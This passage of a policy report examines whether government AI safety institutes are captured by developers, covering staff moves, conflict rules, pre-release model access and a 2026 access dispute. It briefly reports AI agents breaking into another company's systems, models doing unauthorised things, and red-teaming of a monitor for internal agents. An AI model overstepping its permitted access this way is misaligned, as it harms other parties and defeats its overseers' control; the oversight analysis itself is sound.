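Departures to developers should also be slightly better evidence of capture than hires from them. Nearly every institute has to hire from developers, but people who leave can also go to universities, nonprofits or other parts of government. Suppose a reviewer estimates that 60% of captured institutes and 40% of independent ones would lose a senior evaluator to a developer in a given year. Learning of such a move would raise a 20% probability of capture to about 27%. That is still weak evidence, and the SEC results are a reason to give it even less weight, since the people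 who leave may have been the toughest.

Departures become known late, though, and they don't reveal everyone who was hoping for a job. The patent examiners favoured firms that never hired them. An institute could have several staff who are careful not to offend a developer and stay for years because no offer comes.

To repeat the patent study at an institute, a researcher would need to know who led each test, when, and how each developer's model fared. The patent office prints the examiner's name at the top of its letters. An institute tests far fewer models than the patent office examines applications, and it has good reason to assign staff by skill instead of at random. A reviewer will therefore have to read a few cases closely to see what changed in the months before someone left.

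### The UK institute's senior people

The AI Security Institute says its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, but gives no breakdown. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times article on the anthrax test, adds that employees also come from the intelligence agencies. These descriptions are too vague to calculate percentages from, so the public record consists mainly of information about a few individuals.

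Jade Leung was governance lead at OpenAI until 2023, when she left to become the institute's chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, dividing her time between the two jobs, according to Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. Her move from OpenAI is weak evidence of capture because she was joining the institute, not leaving it. But the government wanted its adviser to help the country benefit from AI as well as prepare for its effects, so Leung now helps to run the body that looks for dangers in the models while advising on how to benefit from them. If the institute's reports became gentler after August 2025, a reviewer would have to consider pressure from Downing Street as well as sympathy with OpenAI.

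The fullest record concerns Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who has chaired the institute and its predecessor since June 2023. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) lists four of his investments as directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three and arranged to receive no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold a stake in Faculty, which the department considered out of scope.

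Hogarth sold his stakes at their price in June 2023, when he became chair, instead of their price on the day of the sale, so he couldn't profit from anything that happened to the companies after his appointment, including anything the institute did. That probably cost him a great deal of money, and he called the decision "expensive". The Star reports that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion.

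He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass on confidential information. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural but agreed not to take part in its decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope. The agreement exempted interests he held as a minority passive investor in a collective fund.

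This is unusually good evidence that an institute dealt with a conflict properly, because an outsider can see which holdings were a problem and what happened to them, but it's incomplete. Hogarth declared other investments privately to the department's most senior official, who judged them unrelated to the institute's work. The register doesn't name those investments or the companies his wife has invested in. The public has to trust the official's judgement about what is unrelated to the institute's work, which gets harder as more kinds of company depend on AI. The register also doesn't list any occasion when Hogarth stepped aside.

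Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the institute in April 2024, and he later became its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that technical safety work at a developer also speeds up AI progress overall, which had made him uneasy. He thought most people at the companies meant well, but that market forces constantly pushed them to put speed before caution. A reviewer who recorded only his former employers would miss these concerns.

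Irving has since announced that he is leaving for family reasons. He plans to start a nonprofit research organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area and continue advising the institute. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that he used to think most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside a developer. He now calls that "a bad take" and blames it partly on his "AI lab blinders". He argues that safety teams at the companies choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink.

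That is some of the best public evidence on cultural capture at either institute. A senior hire brought a developer's assumptions about which research was worth doing, but lost them after two years of working elsewhere. This is his own account, however, in a post that encourages others to apply for his job, and people who still held such assumptions would be unlikely to write about them. His departure doesn't fit the pattern that worries critics, although a reviewer would want to know who funds the new nonprofit.

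### Two jobs at once

Matt Clifford helped to build the taskforce that became the institute, though he appears never to have been an ordinary employee of the institute itself. He was the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of July 2025 and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science. In 2026 he joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America, intending to keep the ARIA post.

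The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that a government department had already reviewed the overlap between his two roles and agreed safeguards, under which he would step back from any ARIA business where a conflict might arise. Journalists at Sifted then reported that ARIA held a commercial licence with Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, called the overlap a clear conflict of interest. Clifford announced his resignation five days after joining Anthropic, but agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. Onwurah welcomed his decision and asked to see the conflict-of-interest assessments.

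Nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper, and both ARIA and Anthropic say he had no part in their dealings with each other. The case is useful because the department had assessed the conflict and designed the safeguards before the public knew the conflict existed. If a senior person at an institute had a similar arrangement, outsiders might hear of it only after a change of job drew attention to it.

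The case also shows how much the gap between jobs depends on which public role a reviewer counts. Clifford joined Anthropic about a year after he stopped advising the prime minister, while he was still chairing ARIA. A database that kept only his most recent government policy job would record a gap of about a year, and one that included ARIA would record no gap.

### The directors of the US centre

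In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the US centre, but replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished joining. A department official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he used to work for Anthropic.

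The episode is much better evidence of political control than of a government protecting its testers from a developer's influence. Anthropic was in a legal battle with the administration at the time, after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Burns had also worked for OpenAI, and neither account mentions any objection to that. A rule meant to limit developers' influence would have applied to both companies.

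It could even give the centre's staff a new reason to treat developers unequally. They have seen that someone can lose their job over a link to a company out of favour with the White House, so they may hesitate to write anything that helps Anthropic. A reviewer who looks only for softness towards developers would miss this. To check for it, a reviewer could compare the centre's reports on Anthropic's models with its reports on similar models from companies on better terms with the administration.

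Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. He resigned after about three months, and the department gave no public reason, as Morris reported in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily. An unexplained resignation could result from a dispute over test results, a better offer or an illness, so it shouldn't change a reviewer's estimate of developer capture much. Where Fall works next would be more informative.

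### Moves to developers, and staff on loan

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. A reviewer should look for moves like this, but the move does not show that she favoured the company while in office. She led the institute under President Biden and left soon after a change of government, when senior appointees often leave. A reviewer could next compare how the institute treated Anthropic and its rivals during her last months there.

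None of the three senior figures at the UK institute discussed above provides a similar example, but that is little evidence about the rest of the staff. A young engineer could move from the institute to a developer without any newspaper noticing, and the incentive to do so is strong. The Star reports that the maximum pay below the most senior level is £145,000 a year, and that many staff have turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Some people call such work a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect it to end. The institute could show how often staff move to developers, without naming anyone, by publishing how many technical staff leave each year and what kinds of employer they join.

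Secondments deserve more attention than ordinary hires because the person expects to return to the developer. A secondee's career still depends on the company, which may also keep paying their salary. An institute might have good reason to accept a secondee, such as to learn how the developer's systems work, but a reviewer would want to know which tests the person worked on and what information they could take back.

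It is unclear whether any frontier developer has lent staff to Japan's institute or to the European Union's AI Office. A list of each body's secondees and their home employers would answer this. Secondments from developers to the AI Office would be more serious, because it can enforce rules as well as test models.

### Rules on interests and later jobs

US law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in a matter that affects their own finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption. Ethics rules also generally bar new officials from specific matters involving a former employer for a year, though the agency can authorise an exception. So an evaluator hired from OpenAI normally could not test its models during that time. The public can request senior officials' financial reports, which give holdings in broad bands of value, but more junior staff file confidential reports.

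British civil servants must also declare relevant interests, but mostly to their department. Hogarth's register exists because he is a public appointee. It lists the holdings that caused a conflict and how he disposed of them but, unlike the American forms, gives no amounts and omits investments that the department thought harmless. An American form would let outsiders check for themselves whether a holding was harmless, but it would include less about what the official had agreed to do about it.

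In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules require departing civil servants to seek permission for certain jobs, for up to two years after they leave if they were senior. Departments can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying, and the government publishes decisions about senior people but not about most others. American law mainly restricts contact with the government. Former officials may not represent anyone on a specific dispute or contract they personally handled, and senior ones have a one-year "cooling-off" period before they can lobby their old agency for a client.

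Such limits still allow a lot of indirect influence. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* reports that Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, could not appear before the commission for a year but could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes. BMJ Group's *Practice highlights “critical loophole” in the revolving door* describes emails in which FDA ethics staff told two officials leaving for Moderna that they could still influence the agency indirectly. Both had worked on covid-19 vaccine approvals.

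At an AI institute, the main risk may be what departing staff know, even if they never contact their old colleagues. Suppose an evaluator leaves to run a developer's internal safety tests. She knows which prompts the institute's evaluators try, how long they keep trying and what result they would consider alarming. Her new employer could use that knowledge to make its models safer, or only to make them pass the institute's tests. A ban on lobbying would not prevent this, and although a duty of confidentiality might, it would be difficult to enforce because she uses the knowledge every day.

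The SEC has a useful precedent for making departures public. Former staff must file a notice if they represent a client before the commission within two years of leaving. Chicago Booth reports that the Project On Government Oversight counted 789 notices over five years, more than half of them from former enforcement division staff. An AI institute could ask for a notice whenever a former evaluator deals with it on a developer's behalf. These notices would miss former evaluators who work only on a developer's internal tests, so a count of where leavers go would also be necessary.

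Tabakovic and Wollmann warn, however, that a cooling-off period could deter talented people from taking a public job, and Kempf draws a similar lesson from her finding that the chance of a bank job improved analysts' work. For an institute that already pays far less than the companies, a two-year ban on joining any developer might drive away the people it most needs.

### Whether only developers can train the staff

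The usual defence of hiring from developers is that few other people know how to test these models, which is partly true. Irving points out that some research is easiest at a company, especially if it needs full access to the inner workings of the most capable models. An institute that refused to hire anyone with experience at a developer would probably miss faults that the developer's own staff could find.

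But the scarcity defence works better for some jobs than for others. Xander Davies, who leads the team that extracted the anthrax recipe, studied at Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Adam Beaumont, the UK institute's interim director in 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Fall came from government science. Running an institute, breaking a model's safeguards and judging whether a pathogen recipe would work require different skills, several of which people learn outside the companies. If the most senior research posts went to former developer staff year after year while people like Davies rose no further, scarcity would be a less convincing explanation.

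A shortage of experts may explain why an institute hires a former OpenAI researcher, but not why she keeps her OpenAI shares or leads the next test of an OpenAI model. She could test Anthropic's and Google's models for a year while someone else tests OpenAI's. This would be harder for a small team. If only five people could run a particular test and three came from the same company, excluding all three would leave two, and the institute might reasonably let one of the three help under supervision. A reviewer could learn a lot from whether the institute recorded that decision and gave a reason.

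## Access records: models that companies lend and can withdraw

Even an evaluator who never wants to work for a developer needs access to its next model. Unlike open-weight models, most of the leading American models run only on computers that the developer controls, so before release nobody outside the company can use one without its permission. Records of who received a model, when and on what terms are therefore exposure indicators. Access is often easier to date than a friendship or a hoped-for job, because companies and ministers like to announce that an institute has tested a model. In September 2026 a leading developer left the UK institute out, and the dispute that followed shows how much an outsider can learn from such records.

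### How dependence could soften a test

Suppose an institute finds an embarrassing fault in a developer's model and has to decide whether to publish it. Let v be the value of publishing, L the value of access to the developer's future models, and p the amount by which officials think publishing would raise the chance of losing that access. If they weigh nothing else, they will keep quiet when

p × L > v

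In this example with invented numbers, publishing a finding is worth 10 to officials (v), and being excluded would lose them 100 (L). If they think publication adds 5 percentage points to the risk of exclusion, they expect to lose 5, which is less than 10, so they publish. If they think it adds 20 points, they expect to lose 20 and hold the finding back.

Even a company that would never punish a critic could benefit from officials' caution, because p is only what the officials believe. The technology critic Meredith Whittaker calls this kind of pressure structural capture. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises her account, researchers who depend on industry infrastructure feel implicitly pushed to avoid findings that might jeopardise future access. Like cultural capture, structural capture would rarely meet Carpenter and Moss's standard,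 because the company may have done nothing deliberate.

Keeping quiet might also be the right decision. If access to the next model would let the institute prevent a much worse harm, then L is a benefit to the public, and an independent official could reach the same conclusion. But officials also enjoy being among the few people who see the newest models, and they may easily count that enjoyment as a public benefit.

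Developers have reasons not to withdraw access. The institutes find faults in their models for them, and an exclusion that becomes public leads to newspaper stories and questions in Parliament. An institute that announced every refusal would discourage refusals and so lower p. Keeping refusals private to protect the relationship would raise p.

### What is public about the agreements

The British arrangements began with promises developers made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Six months later, the House of Commons science committee reported that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing, which was supposed to be a focus of its work. Rowe's *MPs on AI* says the committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access contrary to the summit agreement. Research Professional News reported the committee's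 "major concern" about access and its praise for the institute's staff.

Ministers later gave a much more favourable account. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was among a handful of organisations with pre-release access to both Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models. In another debate that Westminster Brief reproduces, a minister said the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed models. "Engaged with" is a weaker claim than "tested", and it would be true even if a company had sent a model once and refused three times. The think tank CEPA says the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, but a reviewer would also need the number released to work out how many it missed.

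The agreements remain voluntary, so developers can withdraw access to their models. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

In the United States, the institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST announced that it would receive major new models from each company before and after release, and would study with the companies how to evaluate and reduce risks. It said it also planned to give them safety feedback jointly with its British partner. The US centre made further agreements with developers in May 2026, and the voluntary scheme for early government access followed in June. When Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model,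 it said it was taking part in the government's voluntary process, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*.

Announcements like these establish that an agreement exists and roughly what it is for. A reviewer would learn more from the terms that they leave out:

- how many days before release the developer must hand over a model;
- whether the agreement covers models that the developer uses only internally;
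- whether the developer sees a report before publication, and what it can remove;
- how much notice either side must give before ending access.

Secrecy about such terms is normal in this field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) states that developers usually give outsiders access to non-public information through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. Both papers deal mainly with private evaluators, which have less standing than a government body, so the institutes may have obtained better terms.

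Captured and independent institutes would probably both have confidential agreements with developers, so secrecy alone is very weak evidence of capture. A leaked clause that let a developer veto unfavourable findings would be strong evidence.

### Four measures of access

The simplest measure is coverage:

coverage = models tested before release ÷ models released

A reviewer should calculate coverage separately for each developer. An institute with 80% coverage overall might have tested everything from four companies and nothing from a fifth, in which case the reviewer should ask about the fifth. The fraction also depends on what counts as a model, a test and a release, and these definitions mattered a lot in September 2026.

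Lead time is the number of days between the institute receiving a model and the developer releasing it. It limits both how thoroughly staff can test the model and how long the company has to fix what they find. It is rarely public. The Star reports that the UK institute published its findings on the original Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced it, but this doesn't show how long staff had worked on the model. Kalkar and colleagues report complaints from private evaluators about very short turnaround times.

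Careful testing can take weeks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the private nonprofit METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An evaluator with four days to test an entire model could miss problems like these and honestly report finding nothing serious.

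Depth of access is how much an evaluator can see and do. Most outside tests run through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns the model's answers. A developer can go further by supplying a version without safeguards, giving access to the model's internal workings, or letting evaluators read logs and interview staff. Evaluators sometimes get one kind of access without another. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI in 2026 investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems, but they could not query the model involved.

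Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest, which they consider the best that current practice achieves, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider neither of the top two levels feasible yet. A developer could therefore, in principle, show an institute a different model from the one it later sold. Nothing suggests that any developer has done this, but a high coverage figure would not rule it out.

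The last measure is who can end the access, and how quickly. Charnock and colleagues distinguish assessments held whenever the developer chooses from those that recur on a schedule, follow a serious incident, or come unannounced. They recommend that the parties agree on access rights in advance, and that a developer give the evaluator its reasons when it denies a request for information. Few outsiders will see such an agreement, but an institute can always report what it asked for and did not get, and a reviewer can check whether it does so for every developer or only for some.

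### September and October 2026

The dispute had a precedent in June, when the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively barring foreign users.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit it to the UK institute while giving access to similar American organisations. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI gave the institute access that month. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release.

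On 7 September, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting the committee had requested in July was only confirmed that week. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*.

De Zoete sent Byrne a letter about the missing model that month. He wrote that the institute spoke with Anthropic daily and that the company had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the letter's further claim that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is narrower than a claim to test every important model. An institute with limited staff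 might sensibly skip a minor update, but it can't know that Mythos 5.1 was minor without testing it or taking Anthropic's word.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give their new models to the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior US official who told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg and that OpenAI declined to comment. The British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with the US government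 and the companies. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything besides Mythos 5.1.

In October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeated the story. According to The Indian Express, Narayan then announced that the institute's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He did not name the others. None of the reports had accused Google of withholding its Gemini 4 Argon model, so naming it doesn't show that the institute had regained the access it lost. Narayan was confident that testing would continue, but he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

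### Coverage in those weeks

The result depends on the counting rule, so a reviewer should set the rule before counting. The rule here covers the six models named in reports of the dispute. A model counts as released on the first day that customers or partners could use it. It counts as tested only if the institute, a government or the developer has said on the record that the institute had it before that day. Reports from unnamed sources don't count either way.

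| Model | First release | Did the UK institute have it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to approved partners | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, to selected cyber defenders | Unknown; testing was under way in October |

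Coverage was therefore between one in six (17%) and five in six (83%). The range is wide because the public record is poor, so it is weak evidence about the institute's access.

The unconfirmed reports describe only what the White House requested. If the request covered all three models of 22 September and both companies complied, the maximum would fall to two in six, or 33%. Neither company has said publicly what it did about those models.

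Another reasonable rule would count a model as released only when it goes on general sale. This would exclude Mythos 5.1, which only approved partners could use, and Argon until its wider launch. The institute tested at least one of the four remaining models and perhaps all four, a range of 25% to 100%. The rule also removes the only confirmed refusal from the figures. An institute that wanted to seem well connected could choose this rule without saying anything false, and the rule would hide more if developers launched more of their most dangerous models to small groups first.

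The list of six omits some of the period's releases, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Adding one more model with an unknown answer would widen the first range to between 14% and 86%. A count also weights all models equally, though missing one with relaxed safeguards may matter more than missing a cheaper variant of a model the institute has already examined.

The institute could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing a short table that lists each model, the date staff received it and the date of release, with a note where a developer declined. The table would not reveal any method of attack. Developers could also publish these dates, and Google could include them in the sections on independent external safety testing in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The release date would need care, because *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and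 Popa, 2026) came out on Google's site on 13 October, almost two weeks after the first cyber defenders received the model.

### Was Anthropic retaliating?

In August the institute published findings about unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5. A few weeks later Anthropic withheld the next version. The timing could be a sign that Anthropic was punishing the institute for its criticism, and if so, this would be the clearest case in the record of a developer doing that.

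The best evidence against it is that OpenAI let the institute test Astra before release, even though the August findings concerned models from both companies, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report. But one company may take criticism worse than the other, or OpenAI may have already handed over Astra when the findings came out.

Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", which matches what it told de Zoete. Excluding every foreign organisation seems less like a punishment than excluding one critic would. But The Star reports that the UK institute was the only non-American government body to get the original Mythos for safety testing. It was therefore the main government tester that a US-only rule could exclude, and in London the rule would have looked much the same as a deliberate snub.

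The explanation also does not establish who made the rule. Reporter.gr reports that Anthropic was working with the US government to widen access gradually, which suggests that the government had some influence over it. The export restrictions in June and the request that Politico reported suggest the same. If the US official was right that the policy applied to every new frontier model, it would also explain what happened with Mythos 5.1, but it should then have applied to Astra too, unless American testers had finished with Astra in time. British officials, who had the most reason to resent a punishment, told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. They were complaining about nationality, although they blamed the companies and not the White House.

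Anthropic had also kept sharing models after earlier findings. In April the UK government told business leaders that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any other model it had assessed. By June Anthropic had given the institute access to Fable before its release. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a finding that a model is uniquely powerful partly advertises it. The August findings were about a model doing things that nobody had authorised, which no company would want to advertise.

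Political control explains the episode better than retaliation, though the company may also have played a part. The dates of the decisions would help to distinguish the two explanations. If Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations before the institute published in August, retaliation is ruled out. If it had planned to include the institute but decided against it after publication, with no request from Washington in between, retaliation would be more likely.

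Whatever the cause, the institute's staff have now lost access between one version of a model and the next. That may have raised p in the formula, and a developer could benefit from their caution even if it had not wanted them excluded. Staff could now lose access to a model by displeasing the White House as well as the developer. To look for an effect, a reviewer could compare the institute's reports on closed models with those on open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. If the reports on closed models grew milder after September and the others did not, and the closed models had not simply become safer, dependence would be a plausible reason.

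### A legal right to test

The European Commission relies less on companies' goodwill. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model if the company hasn't supplied enough information to judge whether it is complying, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026.

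For models that the law covers, a company can't withdraw the Commission's access over a harsh report, so p should be close to zero. But the law applies only to models on the European market, and a company can launch elsewhere first. A model available only to a set of American organisations would probably fall outside the law. If so, the Commission had no better claim to Mythos 5.1 in September than the UK institute did. Article 92 also lets the Commission investigate models but gives it no general right to see every model before release.

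Legal powers don't protect a body from the other routes to capture. The American railway commission had legal powers, and Richard Olney still expected it to come round to the railways' view. The European Commission could still hire from developers, defer to their expertise or decide not to open a case. But its record will allow a test that isn't possible for the UK institute or the US centre. If serious incidents accumulated and the Commission never used Article 92 against a particular company, its inaction would be a conduct indicator, because it could not say that the company had refused access.

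Some laws require developers to admit outsiders but let them choose which ones. Charnock and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, by auditors they hire themselves. Such an auditor may fear that the company will choose someone else the next year, which gives it a reason to be lenient even though the company can't stop all testing.

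### Judging a single test: AEF-1

Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote a standard called AEF-1 for the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, in 2025. It sets minimum operating conditions for an independent outside evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise them, the evaluator needs:

- technical access, which means at least the freedom to put any question to the model and ideally a view of its internals;
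- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests;
- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- control over the scope, the methods and the way it presents the results.

The standard also includes openness about methods. The standard is useful because each condition can fail separately. An institute might have excellent computers and skilled staff but only two days with a model, or two months with it under a contract that lets the developer rewrite the institute's summary.

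An outsider can't complete this checklist for most of the UK institute's tests. The thousands of automated prompts in the anthrax test suggest that the institute has enough computing power and can ask what it likes. The public record seldom gives the number of days of access and doesn't settle how much control developers have over the wording of results. A reviewer should leave those entries blank rather than assume the worst.

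AEF-1 has a more basic limit for studying dependence: it applies only to evaluations that took place. If the institute had met every condition in its tests of Mythos 5, it would have received a perfect score and kept it when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Adan and colleagues similarly say that the standard assumes an evaluator with enough access to be assessed.

### Judging the arrangement: PAAI

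Adan and colleagues designed the PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence) to assess whether an evaluator's arrangements allow it to meet such conditions on its own terms and over time.

Power is divided into design authority, the power to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the answers, and infrastructure authority, which is control of the computers, data, money and models that the test needs. Access covers the terms on which others supply these resources, including how long the supply lasts and whether the supplier can withdraw it. Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits the setting it is meant to inform. An evaluator is independent if it can choose its targets without a provider's approval, publish freely, continue its work from one release to the next, and attack a model without risking its access.

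Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. African teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure never reached more than partial independence. Only two projects reached a high level of independence, and in both the African team also controlled the infrastructure. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve cases are also too few to establish the pattern statistically.

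Their coding rule is still useful for assessing the institutes. Under it, an evaluator has infrastructure authority only if no provider can withdraw the resources at will. The UK institute has public money and designs its own tests, but it fails that condition for any unreleased closed model because the developer can withdraw access. By this rule, its independence from developers is partial at best, however good its staff are. The events of September 2026 showed that it lacked control over access to those models.

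Adan and colleagues also asked whether the African pattern was simply a result of poverty. To find out, they coded the role each of ten institutes played in three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes: a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and hacking in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. The United States did not join the last test, so there are 29 records. The table gives each institute's totals, out of the tests in which it had a recorded role.

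| Institutes | Ran models | Led or designed new parts | Led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Japan, United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| France | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | None |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | None |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | None | None |
| Kenya | None | 1 of 2 | None |
| Canada | None | None | None |

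In every test, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's part grew from labelling answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks about fraud and phishing, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and the scoring used the lead institute's tools. The automated scorers in that test disagreed with human reviewers most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice the mistakes had little control over the tools that made them. Canada is rich and has no record of running models either, so national income alone doesn't explain how the work was divided.

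The coding relies on published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. The pilot report, for instance, names only its three leaders, so the other seven institutes have no recorded role in it. Canada may also have preferred to specialise in languages. Adan and colleagues say the documents can't show whether an institute chose its role or was constrained to it.

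The table measures how much the institutes depended on one another, so a perfect row for the United Kingdom does not contradict the view that its institute depends on developers. The pilot tested Llama 3.1 405B, and the language tests that followed used Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. All three are open-weight models, which the institutes could run without asking Meta, Mistral or Google for early access. To measure dependence on developers, someone would have to code the same roles for tests of unreleased models: who chose the tasks, whose computers ran the model, who scored the answers and who wrote up the result.

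## Joint papers and joint tests with developers

A developer that lends an institute a model often has its engineers explain how the safeguards work and fix faults that the testers find. The engineers sometimes co-write the resulting paper as well. Outsiders can study these papers easily because each one lists its authors and their employers. A joint paper is an exposure indicator, since it shows only that evaluators and company staff worked closely together. But its conclusions, and how the partners announced them, can be conduct indicators.

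### What to count

A reviewer who has an institute's list of publications can measure:

- the share of papers with at least one co-author from a developer;
- how evenly those papers are spread across developers;
- how the topics of joint papers differ from those of papers the institute wrote alone;
- how often the conclusions favour the co-author's company, compared with what others conclude about the same products.

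The share of research attributed to industry depends on how papers are counted. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which covers research on how computers handle language, defines an industry paper as one with at least one industry-affiliated author. Under that rule, a paper with one Anthropic author out of 20 counts the same as a paper written entirely by Anthropic's staff. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, instead divides the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. It compares five leading AI companies with six American universities, and credits the companies with the equivalent of 255 papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, and the universities with 438.

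Who led the work also matters. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort every paper accepted at three large machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, and found 2,328 about AI safety. Google DeepMind staff appeared on 107 of these but led only 42. OpenAI staff appeared on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. The paper estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, and it left out preprints and reports, which make up much of the field's work. None of these counts is for the UK institute or the US centre.

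The index in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) could serve as a baseline. It divides the actual share of AI preprints with both university and company authors by the share expected if authors chose their partners at random. The index stayed below 1 in every month from January 2021 through 2025, meaning the two groups wrote together less often than they would by chance. An institute that scored above 1 would stand out from the universities, but working with companies is much of an institute's job, so METR, a nonprofit that also tests developers' models, would be a fairer comparison.

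To measure spread, let s be each developer's share of all the developer appearances on an institute's joint papers. Then:

effective number of partners = 1 ÷ (sum of each s²)

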